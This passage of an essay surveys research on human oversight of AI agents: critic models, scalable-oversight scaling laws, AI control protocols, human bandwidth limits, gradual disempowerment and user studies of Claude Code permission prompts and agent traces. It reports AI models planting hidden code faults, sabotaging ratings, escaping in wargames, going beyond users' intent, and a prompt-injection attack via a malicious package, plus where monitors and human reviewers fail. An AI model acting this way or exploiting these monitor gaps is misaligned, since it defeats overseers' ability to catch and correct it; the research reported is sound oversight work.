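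The best arrangement in Jain's study combined the checker with a majority vote of raters who saw its evidence, and was right 91.3 percent of the time. Practice may explain part of the gain, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved to 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set. Seeing the checker's evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. So a design that helps beginners may hinder the same people a few weeks later.

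People also judged only about 15 percent of the sentences, and the checker decided the other 1,638 alone. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that it got about 125 of those wrong, roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best arrangement. A system that refers only its low-confidence answers to people will never show them its high-confidence mistakes, so they would also need to check some of its high-confidence answers at random.

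Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved even if machines become better raters. Machines may still have weaknesses that another model learns to exploit. Advanced models might also sabotage the rating, and institutions have far more experience of guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest machines. Finally, people are the source of information about what people value. If a machine could predict a committee's verdicts perfectly, the committee would need to meet only occasionally, to check that the predictions were still right. This last reason seems the most durable, though it supports consulting people about aims more than having them check facts. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, there is little reason to keep people in most decision-making loops.

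### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

The checker in that study was only moderately better than the raters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates what happens when the gap is larger, using AI models as both the overseer and the system being overseen.

They measured the gap in Elo points, a scale from chess. If an opponent's rating is *d* points higher than a player's, the player's chance of winning is

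*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent wins about 24 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. They also gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in four games, because the rules of a game may favour one side. They used these ratings to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher.

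| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

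These estimates allow for help from intermediate models. In "nested" oversight, a trusted model checks one that is somewhat more capable, which checks a more capable one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If two checks each have a 70 percent chance of success, both will succeed only 49 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of overall success in each game, and success still generally fell as the overall gap widened.

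The games somewhat support the hope that flaws are easier to find than to avoid. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. With backdoors, more capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

The percentages are not reliable forecasts, because they come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results of simple games, in which models deceived because a prompt told them to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human reader, and real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. The overseers were also all machines, which developers can improve, while a person's rating stays roughly the same. In a chain of this kind, people can therefore check only the first model directly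 and have to trust the rest. *No One Monitor Fits All*, which compares ways for AI models to monitor agents, found that no method was best for every monitor and that none helped weak monitors much.

### Separate systems that propose, criticise and act

Critique and debate help a person judge work that already exists. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes organising the whole job so that there is something to judge before anyone acts. He argues against the picture of AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, makes plans that nobody else can read, and carries them out.

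In Drexler's "open agency", people give a goal to several generative models, which propose different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people choose among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but he also gives the everyday example of a trip, where a system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the bookings.

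This arrangement produces, as a by-product, much of what a transparent interface needs. If one system plans and another acts, the first has to output its plan in a form the second can follow. A person may be able to read the plan too, and can reject it if it is poorly explained. However, Drexler is describing roles, and he allows that very capable models might fill any or all of them. A plan for a drug trial could be complete and clearly written, yet still too difficult for the person who has to approve it to understand.

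Readers of the proposal asked whether it would be too slow to compete with a single agent, and whether individually well-behaved parts might still collectively push for something nobody wanted, such as ever larger budgets. A defender replied that models could evaluate the plans according to human preferences, without asking a person each time. The system could also put each question to 10 or 20 other models and look for disagreement, though this would require correspondingly more hardware. The reader who had objected about speed had thought that people would make each decision, and withdrew the objection on learning that models of their preferences might do so instead. But this answer gains speed by giving up the feature that made the proposal attractive, because an open agency keeps people in charge only if they take the time to choose among the plans themselves.

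### Relying on the second machine

The main objection to all these methods is that they move the problem of trust without solving it. An official who could not judge the bridge report now has to judge its critic. If the critic comes from the same company as the report's author and was trained on the same data, it may share the author's blind spots. A sufficiently capable critic might also have aims of its own, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out by examining its internal workings. The official may end up approving whatever the critic approves, much as users of coding agents may come to rely on the automated check that has replaced many permission prompts.

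Defenders reply that people routinely depend on experts they cannot fully check, and protect themselves by using experts who would gain from exposing one another. A company's shareholders cannot audit its accounts, but they can hire auditors who don't answer to its managers. Similarly, the council could use a critic from another developer, and the developer could reward critics for each genuine error they find. If two critics each miss one serious error in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only one time in 25. If they have identical blind spots, the second critic adds nothing. The value of a second critic therefore depends heavily on whether the critics' mistakes are independent, and the fact that they come from different companies does not prove that they are.

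The official can test this to some extent. Before relying on a critic, they could have an engineer plant 20 errors in an old report and count how many the critic finds. They can also check some of the new report's claims at random. If two percent of the claims are false, checking 50 gives about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. But if the report contains 2,000 claims and only one false claim matters, the same sample has a one in 40 chance of including it. Spot checks are therefore a good way to catch a careless author, but they can easily miss a rare, serious error or a deliberate one. In mathematics, a small program can verify a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, but no such program exists for a bridge report.

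Even with imperfect critics, the official and the council can make some decisions well. Suppose the debaters agree that repairs would cost half as much as a new bridge but last only 20 years, and that a new bridge would last 80 years but close the main road for two summers. Choosing between them requires no engineering knowledge and depends on what the town can afford and how much disruption its residents will accept. The council is making a real decision as long as the figures are roughly right and nobody has left out another option the town would have preferred. It would rely on the machines for both the figures and the options, and an independent critic with a reason to point out missing options would make that reliance safer.

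## The case that people cannot keep up, and the two conclusions drawn from it

The town council can choose whether to repair or replace its bridge because the question can wait until the next meeting and the decision still belongs to the council. People who doubt that humans can stay in charge of capable machines think neither condition will last. They argue that people take in information too slowly, that any step left to a person will delay the rest of the work, and that organisations that keep such steps will lose to those that drop them. Answering one of these arguments does not necessarily answer the others.

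### Ten bits a second

Wiener stated the problem of speed without numbers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, or ten yes-or-no answers. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignore variations that make no difference to the task. An advanced typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. This gives

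2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

How hard the typist hits a key does not count, because the text comes out the same.

Slow fingers are only part of the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits a second for looking alone. Zheng and Meister's other figures include about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading English and up to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits a second is only a rough average. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

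According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates. Checking an agent's work is mostly a conscious task, so those higher rates would be of little help there.

Anthropic's engineers already cannot keep up with their agents' output. Reading a week of it in 40 hours would mean reading about 2,650 words a minute, more than ten times a normal pace, and would leave no time to decide anything.

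People who cannot read everything their agents write may still be able to decide what the agents should do. At 10 bits a second, picking one plan out of 1,024 takes one second. Nobody could choose sensibly at that pace, because understanding just one of the plans might take a week. A person can therefore steer a machine by giving it very little information, but may need to take in a great deal to steer it well.

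A good interface can reduce the amount of information a person has to take in by selecting what to show. For blind people, Zheng and Meister recommend a device that says aloud which objects and people are present and where they are, instead of an implant that sends raw camera images into the eye. A display can also make use of the eye's rapid processing, as when Shneiderman's team noticed odd stripes among 4,700 dots. An agent's screen might likewise pick out the three changes that matter from 3,000, but if the software picks the wrong three, the user won't be able to tell from the screen.

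Speed matters most when a situation changes faster than people can respond. Zheng and Meister observe that engineers designed roads for creatures that process 10 bits a second. They expect that once people stop driving, machines will use the roads at speeds that make them as unsuitable for people as highways are for snails. This is plausible for traffic, and financial markets have already moved partly in that direction. It does not apply to a council's decision about a bridge that will stand for another ten years whether the decision comes this week or next month.

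### Would a brain implant help?

Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, wants to give people a faster connection to machines. In an interview described in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said that people communicate at about 100 bits a second at best, while computers exchange trillions. He said that even for a friendly AI, talking to people would be like people talking to trees. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines.

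Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this proposal "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are present and ready to be expressed, but they come one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist not involved in their work, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome this limit.

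Neuralink has since reported a record of 11.32 bits a second for moving a cursor with an implant. According to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, the company says this beats most people without motor impairments. That is believable given the results in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, where people using a mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second and those using the Brainfingers headband stayed below 0.5. The tests may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that an implant can move a cursor faster than a hand on a mouse. The record is also very close to the rate that Zheng and Meister predicted, but it does not prove that 10 bits a second is a ceiling, since their own table lists speech at about 39.

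*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why widening the channel between brain and computer may stop helping. More electrodes bring large gains at first, especially for paralysed people, but the limit increasingly becomes how quickly a person can form and confirm an intention. An implant records signals and software recognises brain states in them, but the person means to express only some of those states. A word may be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and people often prepare an action and then cancel it. A system that acted on such signals without waiting for confirmation would be faster, but only by predicting the person's decision, which would leave the person out of the loop. Jiang leaves open whether there is a faster inner stream of plans that an implant could reach, and treats its size as a question for experiments.

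Even Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, concedes that a 1959 modem running at 100 bits a second could transmit everything a person wants to do. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* still defends implants that record far more data. An implant needs detailed recordings to extract a few bits of intention, just as a police camera needs a sharp image to read a short number plate. Angle adds that people want to see and feel themselves moving, even if a spoken description and a robot's help would get the task done. These are good reasons to build implants for patients, but they do not help anyone oversee an agent.

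Musk's complaint is also mainly that people send information slowly, while overseers mostly struggle to absorb it. An implant that let Anthropic's engineers absorb text ten times faster would roughly close their present gap. But people's eyes already take in far more information than people can use, and evidence that an implant helps someone move a cursor faster doesn't show that it could help them understand a report sooner.

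### The slowest step

Where the world will wait for a decision, waiting still has a price. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, when he pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a computation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to work divided between people and machines. If people keep a share *h* of the original working time at unchanged speed, and machines do the rest *s* times faster, then

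speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*.

| Share left to people | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people do 10 percent of the work and machines do the rest 100 times faster, people account for about 92 percent of the time the work now takes, even though they are no slower than before. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic, where agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Eliminating that wait would cut sessions to a fifth of their length.

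A commenter on the cyborgism proposal cited Amdahl's law and thought that the person's constant steering would limit any gain and let autonomous agents win. The commenter would have been very surprised if the method had raised the rate of research by even 50 percent. If machines did their part instantly, a 50 percent gain would mean that the human part took two-thirds of the original working time. The estimate was therefore a guess about how researchers spend their days, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Another participant agreed that full automation would win eventually, but said that nobody yet knew how far human steering could go and wanted tools to extend it.

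The better reply is that *h* measures time, not importance. If a machine had instantly done the preparation that took up 85 percent of Licklider's "thinking" time, he could have worked almost seven times faster and still done all of the thinking himself. Someone who decides only on the goal, the budget and whether to release the result may need much less than 15 percent of the time. Designers can therefore reduce the delay without taking the most important decisions away from people.

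This works only if *h* includes the time it takes to understand the decision. A councillor can vote on a bridge in five seconds but may need an afternoon to read the report first. Skipping the report would speed up the work and the councillor would still vote, but the vote would no longer mean much. A clear and accurate summary would be a better way to save time.

Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size, but people with faster machines tend to attempt larger jobs, and several people can make different decisions at once. A team might direct a hundred times as much work in the same time, though each decision would then cover far more work that nobody had looked at. Most organisations would welcome a tenfold speed-up, but it may not be enough if a rival achieves a hundredfold speed-up by leaving people out of the process.

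### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that AI agents would outcompete tool AIs, which answer questions and leave all the acting to people. Some people had hoped to avoid the dangers of autonomous AI by building only such tools.

Part of the reason is economic. A tool that recommends an action has to wait for someone to carry it out, and that person costs money, works slowly and sometimes rejects good advice. Branwen also argued that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and which calculation deserves more time, and then learn from the results. A system that only answers questions may therefore give worse answers. Coding agents have confirmed this, since an agent that can run a program and read the error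 message has a clear advantage over a chatbot that cannot test its code.

Google's data centres are an example of the economic pressure. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and human operators applied them. By 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment itself, because operators had found that applying its recommendations took too much effort. The operators still set limits on the system and could take back control, so they had moved from in the loop to on the loop.

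This pressure to remove people is stronger in some cases than in others. If a two-minute check prevents a mistake that would lose a company its largest customer, competition favours the company that checks. A company gains most from removing people when they rarely improve the result, or when someone outside the company suffers the consequences of errors. Data-centre cooling was a good candidate because the system could measure temperature and energy use within minutes.

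### When institutions no longer need people's work

Branwen's argument is about which systems people will choose to build and use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer earns a wage too.

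If AI does most of the work people are now paid to do, people lose their wages and the power to strike or to refuse a job they think is wrong. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. This could happen without an AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Governments could intervene, but companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

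People could grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, so they might not notice the loss for some time. In a worse case, businesses run by AI would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggled to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because such a system can still serve a company that no longer needs anyone outside it.

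The weakest step is the inference that if a state no longer needs people's work, it will no longer serve them. States already support many people who do not work, including pensioners, who can vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil revenue, but it was one before it found oil, and several other oil states have never become democracies. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of citizens' economic power, but people would be wise to strengthen them beforehand.

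*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is open to question because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which need reasonably stable states and markets. If AI damaged those institutions badly enough, its own development might slow. But a breakdown severe enough to stop chip production would also hurt people, so this dependence makes the outcome less certain but not safer.

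If Kulveit and colleagues are right, better interfaces alone cannot solve the problem, because a company with an excellent display of everything its agents do may still have no reason to pay anyone to look at it.

### Relying on the machine's values and on automatic safeguards

Some people conclude that humans will lose control over individual steps whatever designers do. They argue that having someone approve actions too quickly to understand them is worse than having no one approve them, because everyone else assumes that somebody is checking. In their view, safety should instead depend on what the machine is disposed to do when no one is watching, and on safeguards that work as fast as the machine does.

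Stock exchanges already have safeguards of this kind. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous close, American exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. Nobody has to notice the fall or order the halt, and the pause gives people time to find out what is happening. An agent could likewise stop automatically if it tried to delete more than a set number of files.

In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a safeguard for models that might deliberately deceive their users. A capable but untrusted model wrote code and sometimes tried to plant a hidden fault. A weaker, trusted model scored each piece of code for suspicion, and people inspected only a small, suspicious fraction of it. This directs scarce human attention to where it is most likely to help. The safeguard can still fail if the weaker model does not recognise suspicious code.

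Good values would be a more general protection, since they could guide a machine in situations that no rule covers, but they are much harder to verify. A model may behave well in every test and badly in situations nobody thought to test, and researchers cannot yet reliably read its aims from its internal workings. Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose beforehand is hardest to follow when people cannot correct the machine later.

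Under this conclusion, people would still have to choose the values, set the limits and revise both after something goes wrong. To revise them sensibly, they have to find out what the machine did and why. They could do this over weeks instead of seconds, but they would need records they could understand.

### Holding machines to what people can follow

The opposite conclusion is that machines should slow down if people cannot keep up with them. Zheng and Meister mention a small example from tournaments of the video game *StarCraft*, where programs may play against people only if their developers limit them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. The limit weakens the programs but keeps the contest worth holding.

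The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes much broader limits in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that governments should prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at levels matching or exceeding the best people. Companies could still build systems with one of these properties or, with greater care, two. AlphaGo, for example, was extremely capable but could only play Go. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "tool AI" and warns that a tool is not automatically safe. He compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but does not act on its own as a pet tiger does.

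*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, explains what it would take to keep such tools under human control. People should be centrally involved in what a system does and should not delegate the key decisions to it. Any part that acts autonomously should come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such figures in other safety-critical fields. In some cases the reason could be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend such proofs to much larger programs.

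To enforce the limits, Aguirre wants governments to track and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so regulators could work through those companies and require security features in the hardware. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't negligent. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

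The obvious objection is that slower AI means slower progress in medicine and science. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but replies that researchers with powerful tools could still do a great deal. He adds that people can build more autonomous systems later if they learn to make them safe, but may be unable to reverse a loss of control. This is a strong argument for caution if the danger is large, though it is less persuasive to someone with a fatal illness, who may not live to benefit from the delay.

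Others doubt that rival countries would accept such limits. Aguirre answers that the United States and China are competing to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first", because neither could control what it built. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, but one that expected to keep control would have a selfish reason to cheat, so any agreement needs inspections as well as persuasion. Because few companies make the chips, new ones would be easier to monitor than those already in use. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering a cap to maintain its effect.

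A cap on computing power would not by itself make AI understandable. Even a small language model can write much faster than a person reads, and a programmer can turn a tool into an agent with a short script that carries out each answer and feeds back the result. Governments would also need rules about how companies use AI, such as mandatory pauses before certain actions, to keep it at a pace people can follow. Strict liability may be the most promising part of the plan because it directly addresses the competitive argument by making careless autonomy expensive for the company that profits from it, provided that courts can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay.

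Limits on AI may also be harder to impose now than when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. He could then describe autonomy as lagging behind AI's other abilities, and he thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the best systems of that time. Companies have since come to rely on agents for much of their work, so limits that would have stopped them from building a product then might now require them to withdraw it.

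Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face defend a narrower limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths a programmer has written, which tools to use, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code by itself. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, because a mistake can spread through more actions before anyone intervenes. They favour partly autonomous systems that people can still override.

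This proposal would be less restrictive than Aguirre's, since it allows capable models and rules out only full autonomy. But it is hard to say where full autonomy begins. Coding agents already write and run their own code, usually within limits their users set, and those limits may be strict or almost meaningless. A rule would have to specify which actions an agent may not take alone, and someone would have to check that companies had not just added an approval button that people press without careful thought.

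Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. A fully automatic response might have started a war, but people caught the error because they had a few minutes to compare the warning with separate detection systems. Someone who has only an agent's own account of its work has no independent source to compare it with.

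## Do people catch errors when an AI agent shows its work?

The people who caught the false alarm of 1980 had a single warning to examine and a strong reason to examine it. People who oversee AI agents see a long series of routine actions, in which mistakes are rare and often look like correct actions. Several studies published in 2026 measured how often people notice these mistakes.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

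Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of them. But many users find the prompts a nuisance. About 62 percent have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules would let the agent run almost anything.

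To see whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of "auto mode", in which a language model reviews potentially harmful actions before the agent takes them. Anthropic's published totals imply the following overlap.

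| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89 percent. Using both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, or about one extra command for every 175 sessions in which somebody answered prompts.

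If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught six, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognise. The bridge report's critics might have the same problem of shared blind spots.

The testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Approval fatigue is still a likely cause, but it can't be the main one, because even testers early in a session missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

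Anthropic was testing its own product, which is more useful to customers if it can work for hours without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Programmers who saw a command that would erase their own company's database might well be more careful. On the other hand, people usually pay more attention when they know someone is evaluating them.

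Records of real use support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4 percent did. But a language model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own modes, the groups may have differed in other ways.

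The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. Willison also notes that the check let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Among other things, Willison worries about a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but it runs a program that steals the user's data. Reading the approval prompt carefully would not help much, because the command's text does not reveal the theft.

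An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic's engineers did not want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. When they tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People who use Claude Code see both the explanations and the commands, and may be open to the same kind of persuasion.

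The article also suggests that a person could still help by clarifying what they had agreed to. The check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without wanting it to overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows what they meant, so a question about that specific doubt would draw on information the check doesn't have. A prompt that only displays the next command leaves the user to review it, which the check does better.

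Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if the reviewer studies the change, but the experiment gives little reason to think that an ordinary permission prompt will make them do so.

### Three studies of a browser agent

A permission prompt shows a single action with little context. A trace supplies the context, but it can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer would take.

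Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to make such traces more useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

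The researchers first watched participants use the existing interface to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site, and calculating what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

Participants could have found many of these errors on the screen. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

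Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three shorter displays by hand and tested them. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would not bring guests. Participants saw a finished answer and had to judge whether it was correct.

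When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. They took almost nine minutes on average with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. Each display came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments support the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look reasonable because it leaves out the details of each step, which is where the mistakes were.

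For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

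With the new display, participants took about 230 seconds on average when they correctly identified a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, but with 48 judgements per display, that is a difference of only two judgements. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. They got two more judgements right because they no longer rejected correct answers.

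Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The green check marks may be partly to blame, since a requirement got one if the agent's trace listed it as met, even wrongly. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer was obvious, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

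With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. People who use an agent to save time would rarely redo the task. Still, a display that saves time and raises confidence without helping users catch more errors could do harm, because more confident users may check less.

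### Code that looked fine

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies knew their task was to judge the agent's answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) instead studied people who were trying to get a job done. Its coauthors include Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debates.

Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, along with a comment explaining the problem. The other two passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements (a "silent defect"). Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

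In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of 71 tasks. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of them. In 34 of the 43 where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

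| What the participant did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind.) The largest drop was between the first and second rows. Participants were willing to check, but often they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

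People who recognised a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily reward less effective reviewers.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so a person in the shop owner's position may feel no more doubt than an expert would.

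A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it 50 percent of the time (12 of 24). When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it only 9.1 percent of the time (1 of 11), though this figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants caught about 40 percent of silent defects both before and after the visible failure, so the failure did not make them better reviewers in general.

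Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had really worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did not check more often, but more of their checks revealed the defect, and they were better at recognising it when they saw it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. People who use an agent at work seldom get such prompt and complete feedback. They usually find out about a silent defect when it causes trouble, and may never connect it with their approval of the code.

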